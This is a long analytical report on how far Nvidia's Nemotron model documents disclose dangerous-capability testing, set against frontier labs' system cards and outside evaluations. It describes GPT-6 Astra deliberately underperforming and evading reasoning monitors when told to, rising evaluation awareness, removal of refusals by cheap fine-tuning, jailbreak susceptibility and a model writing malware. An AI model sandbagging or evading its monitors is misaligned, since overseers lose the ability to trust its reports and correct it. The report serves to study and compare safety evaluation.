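# Disclosure of Dangerous-Capability Testing in Nvidia's Nemotron Models

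## Dangerous-capability tests and the Nemotron models

Nemotron is a family of language models from Nvidia, the American company best known for the chips that train and run much of today's AI. Nvidia publishes the models with open weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further. It also releases much of the training data and the recipes. Nvidia markets the larger models for agents, which are systems that plan, use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision.

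Several leading AI developers test their most capable models for a few severe risks before release. They check whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, whether it could break into computer networks, and how far it could get on long tasks alone, including AI research, copying itself or evading oversight. They usually publish the results in a system card, a long report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Nvidia mostly publishes technical reports and model cards. A model card is a shorter, standard data sheet on a model's purpose, training, scores and limits. This section covers what Nvidia's documents disclose about tests for severe risks.

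Nvidia has disclosed a good deal about how it built the Nemotron models and trained them to decline unsafe requests, but much less about how much they could help someone trying to cause serious harm. For Nemotron-4 340B, the oldest of the main releases, Nvidia reported content-safety results but no dangerous-capability results. It is unclear whether Nvidia ran dangerous-capability tests and did not publish the results.

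### Three kinds of test

Suppose a bookshop puts a chatbot on its website and tells it never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is in a famous one. The chatbot declines, although it could have answered.

The shop could ask the chatbot a few hundred plain questions about endings and count the spoilers. This is content-safety testing. A policy defines the unwanted answers (spoilers here, hate speech or criminal advice in real use), and the score is how often the model gives one. The shop could also pay someone to try to trick the chatbot into revealing endings, say by posing as a librarian who needs a catalogue entry or by asking for the plot as a crossword. That would be a test of safeguards, which measures how well the refusals and filters hold when someone tries to get round them.

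Neither exercise measures how many endings the chatbot could give. A chatbot can get a perfect score on the spoiler count whether its training data included every detective novel or none. To find out how many endings it could give, a tester has to remove the refusals, perhaps by deleting the instruction or by using a copy that answers everything, and then ask again, allowing several attempts. Dangerous-capability testing works the same way. It measures whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, or could act harmfully by itself, even if it normally refuses.

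Testers try to measure uplift, the extra success a person has at a harmful task with the model compared with other available tools. A model can give accurate answers about a dangerous subject and still provide almost no uplift if people can easily find the same information in a library or online. For a difficult laboratory procedure, nobody can know the uplift without a trial.

Different kinds of tests are easy to confuse because they can cover the same subject matter. A recent example is *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) by Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs benchmarks. Scale's FORTRESS benchmark covers national security and public safety, with 500 dangerous prompts, many of them disguised, and 500 harmless look-alikes. Lower scores are better on both halves. Scale ran it on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small recent model, before and after giving the model extra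 safety training. With the model's reasoning mode on, the risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3. Wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not drop.

The model's compliance with dangerous requests changed considerably, while its measured science knowledge stayed the same. FORTRESS covers weapons and attacks, but it tests safeguards. A model could score low because it has expert knowledge but refuses firmly, or because it has little relevant knowledge.

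### What changes with open weights

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can supplement the model's refusals by filtering requests, closing accounts, and correcting or withdrawing the model when a problem is found. These additional protections do not apply to a copy that someone has downloaded. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst on a closed network, where no provider filters the exchanges between the user and the model.

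The refusals are a product of training, and further training can alter them. In another of Scale's experiments, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model of 74 billion parameters, at first declined 8% of requests to profile people by traits such as a guessed national origin or religion. After a training run that took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, it declined 59%. Scale was making the model more cautious, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the trainer rewards, and a different trainer could reward compliance. The $186 figure is at most a rough guide to the cost of removing refusals, because the experiment changed one narrow behaviour in one direction.

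In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia describes about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages, which it used when fine-tuning the largest model in the family after pretraining. Nvidia released both the finished model and the base model from before this fine-tuning, so a user who wants no refusals may not need to remove any safety training.

Nvidia wants people to retrain its models. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B*, the licence for the 2024 release permits anyone to modify and redistribute the models. In November 2026 Nvidia published an open chemistry dataset and training recipes so that researchers could build specialised scientific agents on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is ordinary, useful science, but it also means that a chemistry score from release day describes a model that Nvidia expects others to improve at chemistry.

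Nvidia also cannot recall the models. It lists eighteen companies that host Nemotron models and several programs for running them at home. Unsloth distributes *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a converted copy of Bolt for use on local machines. If a tester discovered a serious hazard later, Nvidia could take down its own copies and ask others to do the same, but copies people had already downloaded would remain on their disks.

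A content-safety score for an open-weight model describes the model as released, and any competent user can change that score by modifying the model. The model's underlying ability to do a harmful task is harder to remove, and fine-tuning can increase it, so a careful test should include some attempt to fine-tune the model for that task.

Nvidia argues, correctly, that open weights give teams more visibility than access through a company's interface alone. A university or a government institute can test a Nemotron model for anything it likes without asking permission. But the audit that Nvidia recommends to business users includes checks for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads), data leakage, unsafe outputs, resistance to jailbreaks, bias, and changes in behaviour after customisation. A firm about to deploy a customer-service agent needs these checks,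 but they mostly test content safety and safeguards, and do not cover weapons uplift. Independent testing after release also comes too late to inform the developer's decision to release the weights, which cannot be reversed.

### The releases and their base models

The table lists the main releases. It gives both total and active parameter counts for the Nemotron 3 models, because they use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) to process each piece of text.

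| Release | Date | Parameters | Who trained the base model | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | Nvidia | Technical report, model cards |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 253 billion | Meta (Llama 3.1 405B) | Technical report, model card with subcards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | Nvidia | Technical report, model card |
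| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion, 12 billion active | Nvidia | Technical report, model card |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | Nvidia | Technical report, model card |

Nvidia pretrained most of the models in the table itself, including Nemotron-4 and Nemotron 3, though people often assume that Nemotron models are reworked versions of other developers' models. It pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* on 20 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and used other developers' models as teachers in later training.

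Llama-Nemotron is the exception. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia built Ultra from the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It reduced the model's size using an automated search for a more efficient design, then trained it on 153 billion tokens to recover lost performance before teaching it to reason. That is less than 1% of the amount of text used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Most of Llama-Nemotron Ultra's knowledge, including any hazardous knowledge, probably came from Meta's training, so a reader looking for dangerous-capability tests has to search both companies' documents.

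The Nemotron name also covers models that are not in the table. Some are smaller research models built on Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. For example, Nvidia trained OpenReasoning-Nemotron from Qwen2.5. The clearest connection with the French developer Mistral is a partnership. *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, a German news report by Hintze from December 2026, lists Mistral among the members of the coalition that is developing the next Nemotron generation with Nvidia. Joint development does not necessarily mean starting from Mistral's weights, and readers have to check each model's origin because they can't infer it from the Nemotron name.

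The next generation's name is also easy to confuse with an older model's. Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 that a Nemotron 4 family would begin to appear in early 2027. This family has a new architecture and shares only a number with the Nemotron-4 340B of 2024. Nemotron 3.5, which includes Lightning, Bolt and Super VL, comes between Nemotron 3 and Nemotron 4. Lightning came out in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (2026).

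### Six questions for each release

A developer's statement that it "evaluated the model for safety" can describe almost any kind of testing. Readers can compare releases by asking six questions.

1. Which domains did the testers cover? Weapons chemistry, virology, network intrusion and long unsupervised work are separate skills, and a reassuring result in one says little about the rest.
2. What method did they use? A multiple-choice quiz measures knowledge. A simulated company network shows whether the model can carry an attack through to the end, and a trial with human volunteers can measure uplift.
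3. How much elicitation did they do? Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability before anyone trusts its score. It can include tools, repeated attempts, more time to reason, fine-tuning and the removal of refusals.
4. What was the result? A number with a comparison is worth more than an assurance that the risk was acceptable.
5. What threshold did the developer set? If nobody has said in advance which score would delay a release or call for more protection, nearly any score can pass as good news.
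6. Who ran the test? It may have been the developer's own staff, a paid contractor or a government institute, and they differ in what they stand to gain and in how much access they have.

The same questions apply to Scale's work on Lightning, although it tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. Scale ran 1,000 prompts on national security and public safety with the reasoning mode on and off. Before the extra training, the same weights had a risk score of 25.8 with reasoning and 56.4 without it. Scale compares the improved Lightning with other models on its public leaderboard, where it is ahead of many leading models. That ranking does not show whether a score of 15.3 is low enough for a model that anyone can download. Scale wrote the benchmark, supplied training data for the improvement and measured the outcome.

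In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) presented a joint whitepaper by Microsoft and Nvidia that offers businesses a shared list of risks, with evaluations and controls. Nvidia followed it in December with Model Risk Bench, a framework to which Microsoft contributed. According to Hintze, it covers cybersecurity, privacy, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. "Cybersecurity" here could mean how easily an attacker can manipulate the model, or how well the model can attack other systems. Only the second is a dangerous capability, and readers have to look at the individual tests to see which one a framework measures.

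### How to read an absence

When a release document contains no result for, say, biological weapons, either the developer ran no test, it ran one and did not publish the result, or somebody published the result elsewhere.

The last is common enough to rule out first. Scale's results for Lightning are on Scale's own website. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the natural place to look is Meta's documentation of Llama 3.1. However, a result found this way applies to the version the testers used, and Nvidia changed the Llama model considerably before releasing it under a new name.

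An outsider usually cannot tell an unpublished test from one that never happened. A company may have decent reasons for withholding details, such as a fear that they would help the wrong people. But that better justifies withholding the test questions than the fact of the test, and other developers publish scores without the questions. Nvidia may also not have tested because it did not consider its models frontier models. In an early-2025 copy of its Frontier AI Risk Assessment, the company's policy on risks from its most capable models, Nvidia wrote that it was not developing frontier models at the time. By June 2026, it was calling Ultra "frontier-scale" in its model card, *nemotron 3 ultra 550b a55b* (2026).

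The document does not report dangerous-capability testing, so it gives customers, governments and outside researchers no evidence on the subject. The omission is weak evidence that Nvidia did not have a thorough and reassuring result, since a developer with one would have good reason to publish it. It is not evidence that the model is either dangerous or safe.

Confirming that Nvidia's documents don't mention dangerous-capability tests takes some work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is divided into pretraining, post-training, quantization (compressing the model so that it runs on less memory) and inference, and a reader going by those headings would miss the safety material in the post-training part. A reader might also expect safety material in Llama-Nemotron Ultra's *Safety & Security* subcard, which gives the model's intended applications, the licences that restrict its use and the rules for access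 to the training data. Keyword searches can mislead too, since "biology" appears in the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* report as a subject of the science training data.

*Llama-Nemotron* includes results on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark with a large share of chemistry questions, and Nvidia reports that Ultra led the open models on it. This is evidence of scientific ability, some of which would be useful to a person with bad intentions. But GPQA-Diamond was not designed to test whether a model helps with the steps at which weapon-makers get stuck, and it does not compare the model's help with what a person could do without it. A high score is therefore a reason to run a dangerous-capability test, but it cannot replace one.

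If none of a release's documents, including appendices and subcards, reports such a test, the accurate description is "not reported". Writing "not tested" would be a claim about what happened inside Nvidia, which would require a statement from Nvidia or from someone who was there.

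## What frontier labs' system cards report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a written policy that sets the capability levels, in a few areas of severe risk, at which the company must take extra precautions. They report in their system cards whether a new model has reached any of those levels. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long, and OpenAI gives sixteen pages to biology alone in its latest card, which Turner (2026) reviewed in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

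### How each lab sets its levels

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model could speed up the development of better models. Each category has two capability levels, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released its newest models. The biology part has separate sections for tests relevant to the High level, tests relevant to the Critical level, and tests that OpenAI includes for information, so a reader can match a score to the decision it informed.

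OpenAI's system card covers the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In the passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. Biology and chemistry share a single rating, so readers cannot tell from the rating alone which of the two led to it.

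Google follows Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without added protections, and tests whether a model has reached them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes a new set of lower levels that trigger an assessment earlier. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An open-weight developer has no use for most of that protection once it has published the weights.

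Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and a summary in the model card, so anyone who reads only the card will miss much of the evidence. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the generation before today's Gemini 4, Google DeepMind explains how it decides what to test for CBRN risks. Its staff draw on published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement to find scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful uplift. They then estimate the harm, but describe those estimates as highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce.

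Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has a lighter set. Capability scores therefore apply to both versions, but scores for willingness to do a task apply only to the version tested. Anthropic has since released version 5.2.

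Labs also revise these cards after release. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several errors and credited the Center for AI Safety, a research group, with contributing to one of the biology evaluations. OpenAI changed its September card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in the card's first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Anyone who says a result is missing from a card should therefore note which version they read.

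### Biology

SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, ran one of the biology tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It had access to the model for three weeks before release and described its assessment in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The main knowledge test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio ran the full set at least ten times. Astra answered about 61% correctly, roughly three percentage points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The baseline for experts with doctorates is 21.6%. Astra's score rose slightly on a test about human pathogens and fell on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio concluded that the model remained very capable but was not a distinct step up.

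SecureBio was fairly thorough in drawing out the model's full ability. OpenAI normally trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen the exchange and block such requests. SecureBio tested one version with the biology classifiers off and another, which it calls "railfree", with neither classifiers nor trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. The knowledge scores leave out any question the model refused, so they reflect its ability rather than the help an ordinary customer would get.

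SecureBio also tested whether the model, working as an agent, could get past the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree version scored 69.8%, against 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. The assessment's most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, the system had blocked every request throughout.

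OpenAI could fix the fault because SecureBio found it before release. In a closed model, weak refusals are a problem mainly when someone gets past the classifiers or is allowed to use the model without them, whereas a downloaded copy has no classifiers to catch what its refusals miss.

SecureBio's assessment did not measure uplift directly. It used knowledge tests, agent tasks, a refusal test and manual questioning by its own virologists, none of which compares what a novice can do with and without the model. A score three times the expert baseline makes substantial uplift more plausible, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

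OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, quoted by Turner, describes three exploratory evaluations meant to measure some of the skills that quizzes miss. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public, so it cannot recall the answers. In EUREKA-Bench, it has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In the third, an outside company, Sequitur Research, asked the model to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones.

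GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology and slightly better on those for the Critical level. OpenAI kept the model's biology rating at High. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, doubts that it deserves Critical but is not confident.

### Long tasks without supervision

Autonomy is harder to define because it combines several abilities. OpenAI's nearest category is AI self-improvement. OpenAI reports that none of the three models in the earlier GPT-5.6 family reached the High level in that category.

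In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent receives published papers about an AI tool for biology and has to rebuild the tool by itself. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. This is AI research, although reproducing a published method is less demanding than inventing one. SecureBio ran the test to learn about biological risk, and the result alone does not place the model at any level of self-improvement.

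The best evidence on the ability to avoid oversight is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to read that reasoning for signs of trouble. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it deliberately underperformed on tests without being detected, and in certain sabotage tasks it sometimes evaded the monitors OpenAI uses internally. The testers saw no sign of coded messages hidden in ordinary text. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some of the tests OpenAI reported in November.

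If a model can do badly on purpose without being noticed, its low scores on other tests, such as weapons tests, are less reassuring. But OpenAI told the model to do this, so the results do not show that Astra does it unprompted.

OpenAI also tested how GPT-6 Astra tends to behave when it isn't asked to misbehave. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

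### From a test result to a release: the "Critical" cyber rating

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI defined two ways a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

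OpenAI's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it began to tighten its controls before later tests settled the question. SecurityWeek reported that, in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It also found two previously unknown flaws by itself.

Irregular, an outside security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are probably a poor guide to how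 difficult a challenge is for a model. On another Irregular test, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack from planning to completion, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

Because of the rating, OpenAI had to add safeguards even when its own staff used the model. It encrypted the model's saved weights, isolated the systems that ran it, monitored all of its tool use and kept people on call to stop it. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI used it internally, and only some staff could use it at first. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It added some of these controls partly in response to an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models.

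OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It had announced beforehand that it would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then extend access for defensive purposes. The model declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model with tools. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with the same Critical rating. It was easier to trick in testing, so OpenAI made it more cautious about high-risk requests.

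On 1 December the British government's AI Security Institute published a test that allowed outsiders to check the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence body, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no weak point planted for models to find.

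| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | Critical |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 78%.

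In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's earlier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

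The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice an intruder during fifteen hours of activity.

The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, which seems right. Zero Energy tests the second way to meet the definition, a new attack on a well-defended target. One simulated target could not establish the rating alone, but the result fits with the previously unknown flaws that tests by OpenAI and Irregular had found in real software. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, also suggests that the two levels reflect a real difference in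 ability.

The "Critical" rating meant that OpenAI would add safeguards, not that it would keep the model to itself. Nearly all of those safeguards depend on OpenAI keeping the weights. If an open-weight model got the same scores, its developer would have to choose between releasing it without those safeguards and not releasing it at all. Such a developer therefore needs the test result before release more than OpenAI does.

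### What the labs decide for themselves

The levels are mostly described in words, so when OpenAI's staff assign a rating, they have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be. They also judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind similarly relies on internal judgement in its estimates of harm. Outside tests such as the AI Security Institute's reduce this reliance, but only for the models and risks they cover. The institute's published results for Zero Energy cover three OpenAI models, and it expects to test other labs' models later.

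A lab also decides which of its models need a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in 2025, explaining that it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. Nvidia described its own models similarly that year.

Labs also choose when to publish. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. A week later it had still not published one. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre and objected that Google did not report results for fine-tuned versions of its models, which can behave very differently from the originals. The same objection applies to any company that adapts a model and relies on tests of the original version.

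Mowshowitz questions whether the tests reported in the GPT-6.2 card still work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as this continues, and he thinks OpenAI has no real plan for the decline in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning, though he credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High for self-improvement.

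OpenAI had conceded part of this in September. It listed evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests and wrote that the decline in monitoring showed the need for methods that do not rely only on a model's written reasoning. It added that its evidence of evasion came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade. That is a fair point about the model's likely behavior now, but it does not address Mowshowitz's worry about later models. He and his readers could debate the question only because OpenAI had published the unflattering results.

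### The standard in 2024

Much of this reporting is too recent to be a fair standard for an older release. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

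Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B the following month. By then, two leading labs had committed in writing to assessing severe risks, so it is reasonable to ask whether Nvidia reported any test for such risks, even a simple one. It would be unreasonable to expect its documents to report tests on a hardened simulated network or weeks of outside virology testing.

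## Nemotron-4 340B: content safety measured, dangerous capabilities not reported

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, presenting it mainly as a free way for developers to generate synthetic data, which is text from one model that is used to train another. There are three versions. The base version continues whatever text it receives, and the instruct version answers questions and follows instructions. The reward version grades answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer can generate many answers with the instruct version and keep only those with high grades.

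According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained the base model on 9 trillion tokens, of which 70% were English text, 15% multilingual text and 15% code. By the usual estimate, pretraining took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. To make the instruct version, Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Models generated more than 98% of the fine-tuning data. Nvidia first used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and later used unfinished versions of Nemotron-4.

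It made sense for Nvidia to check content safety, because a data generator that writes toxic or criminal text can pass it on to every model trained on its output. If Nemotron-4 340B has expert knowledge of weapons, that could spread in the same way. The licence lets anyone use the model's output commercially, and Nvidia claims no ownership of it.

### The AEGIS evaluation

Nvidia describes its safety tests in section 3.4.3 of the technical report. The main test uses AEGIS, Nvidia's own collection of prompts and classifiers for content safety. To build it, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) took prompts from a harmlessness dataset published by Anthropic, collected answers from a Mistral model, and had twelve annotators sort the exchanges into risk categories such as hate, violence and criminal planning. Each label was based on at least three annotations, and the annotators agreed about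 74% of the time. Of the 1,199 items in the test portion, 639 are labeled unsafe, 412 safe, and 148 "Needs Caution", which marks cases with too little context to decide.

Nvidia gave the test prompts to Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct and, for comparison, to Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. An AEGIS classifier, which is itself a language model, then labeled each answer safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe answers to categories. Each model's score is the percentage of its answers labeled unsafe.

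Nvidia shows the percentages in a chart but not in the text. It calls Nemotron's rate "very low" and the two models comparable. It found negligible numbers of unsafe answers in seven categories, including violence, threats and self-harm. Some unsafe answers remained in criminal planning and regulated substances (mostly drugs, alcohol and tobacco), and Nvidia planned to reduce them in later updates. It does not comment in the text on the other four categories: hate, sexual content, profanity, and guns and illegal weapons.

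In a footnote, Nvidia warns that the classifier can wrongly flag safe answers and miss unsafe ones, and it promises to use human labels in future work to measure how often this happens. Ghosh and colleagues tested classifiers of the type Nvidia used on their own test set. The version that treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe had an F1 score of 0.85, and the version that treats it as safe had a score of 0.76. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe items the classifier catches, and a perfect score is 1.) Nvidia does not specify which version judged Nemotron.

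Such errors matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of safe answers and misses 20% of unsafe ones. A model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time would get a measured rate of 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.8%. A model with twice that true rate would get about 3.6%. Over 1,199 answers, the two would differ by about nine flagged answers, a gap that chance alone could hide. The AEGIS result is decent evidence that neither model often gives clearly unsafe answers to plain requests, but it would not reveal a modest difference between them.

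### Weapons and hacking in the AEGIS categories

Nvidia defines the twelve AEGIS categories in the last appendix of the technical report. The report sometimes gives the number as thirteen, apparently counting "Needs Caution". The category "Guns and Illegal Weapons" lists biological and chemical weapons as examples. An answer belongs there if it encourages a crime involving such weapons or could help someone commit one, for example by explaining how to make them. The definitions do not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

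AEGIS could therefore detect a model that gives instructions for making a chemical weapon, but very little of the dataset concerns weapons. Ghosh and colleagues count 516 exchanges under guns and illegal weapons, out of about 26,000 in the full dataset. If the test portion has the same mix, it contains about two dozen such exchanges, and many of them probably concern ordinary guns and explosives.

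The classifier also judges whether an answer breaks the policy, without checking whether the answer is correct. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, someone asks how to send a bomb to a friend without getting caught. The Mistral model's reply is muddled and would be of little use to a bomber, but the annotators labelled it as a violation under both weapons and criminal planning. That label is right under a content policy, but in a capability test the same reply would be evidence that the model knew very little.

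As with the bookshop chatbot, a model with expert knowledge could get a perfect score by refusing unsafe requests. It could even get one while helping a user who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking laboratory questions, because each answer would look safe by itself. So Nemotron and Llama 3 could have similar unsafe-answer rates but differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens.

Hacking is not among the twelve categories. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators write in their own category when none fitted, and "Malware/Security" was one of nine they added this way, all of them rare. Autonomy does not appear at all, and it would be hard to capture by labelling conversations, since the danger lies in what a model can do over a long task. Ghosh and colleagues do not claim their list is comprehensive. They designed it for moderating what people and chatbots write to each other, so the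 gaps are understandable.

Nvidia followed the original dataset with *Aegis2.0* (2025), which also contains content-safety data. It appears as "Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2" in the model card for *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), a newer Nvidia classifier.

### Garak and human red teaming

In the first version of the technical report, Nvidia described only the AEGIS evaluation. In an August 2024 revision, it also described an automated scanner called garak and human red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers.

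*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sends a model up to thousands of hostile prompts and checks the replies by searching for telltale words or using a classifier. The tool measures how often a model fails in known ways, such as obeying planted instructions, repeating its training data or agreeing to write malware. It mostly tests safeguards and reliability.

Nvidia scanned Nemotron-4 340B in ten areas at several stages of development and describes the results as "nominal to good", but the specific findings it lists are less favorable.

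- **Malware.** The model refused some requests for help with malware but not all. It sometimes responded both to blunt requests, such as one to write a virus, and to requests for a component, such as a way to disable antivirus software. Nvidia did not assess whether the code worked.
- **False answers.** When Nvidia asked leading questions about impossible logic problems, the model answered yes or no anyway. It also denied that some prime numbers were prime.
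- **Jailbreaks.** The model was susceptible to existing jailbreaks, with a "pass rate below 30%". Nvidia does not define the rate, but the context suggests that the model withstood fewer than 30% of the attempts.

The malware scan is the closest thing in the report to a cyber test. It shows that the model was often willing to help, but not how good the help was. Running the code on an isolated machine would have been a first step towards finding out, but Nvidia states that it did not do this. For most other dangerous capabilities, Nvidia reported no result, so readers cannot tell whether it tested for them.

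Weak refusals also make the missing capability information more important. Nemotron-4 340B sometimes complied with plain requests, so an ordinary user could draw on whatever skill it had at writing malware. If it had reliably refused, that skill would have mattered mainly to people able to retrain it or get around its safeguards.

Nvidia does not report the results of the human red teaming, how many people took part, or which subjects they tried. In a separate human evaluation with 136 prompts, trained annotators compared Nemotron's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, mainly for helpfulness and truthfulness. Only four of those prompts were in the miscellaneous category that included adversarial ones.

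### The announcement and the model cards

Nvidia said the instruct version "underwent extensive safety evaluation, including adversarial tests" and performed well on a wide range of risk indicators. It advised users to check the model's output themselves and referred them to the model card for details of the evaluation. The table shows how much detail each document contains.

| Document | Safety tests named | Results given |
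|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Adversarial tests, unspecified | "Performed well" |
| Technical report, first version | AEGIS | Chart of unsafe-answer rates, with a short discussion |
| Technical report, August 2024 revision | AEGIS, garak, human red teaming | The same AEGIS results and the garak findings |
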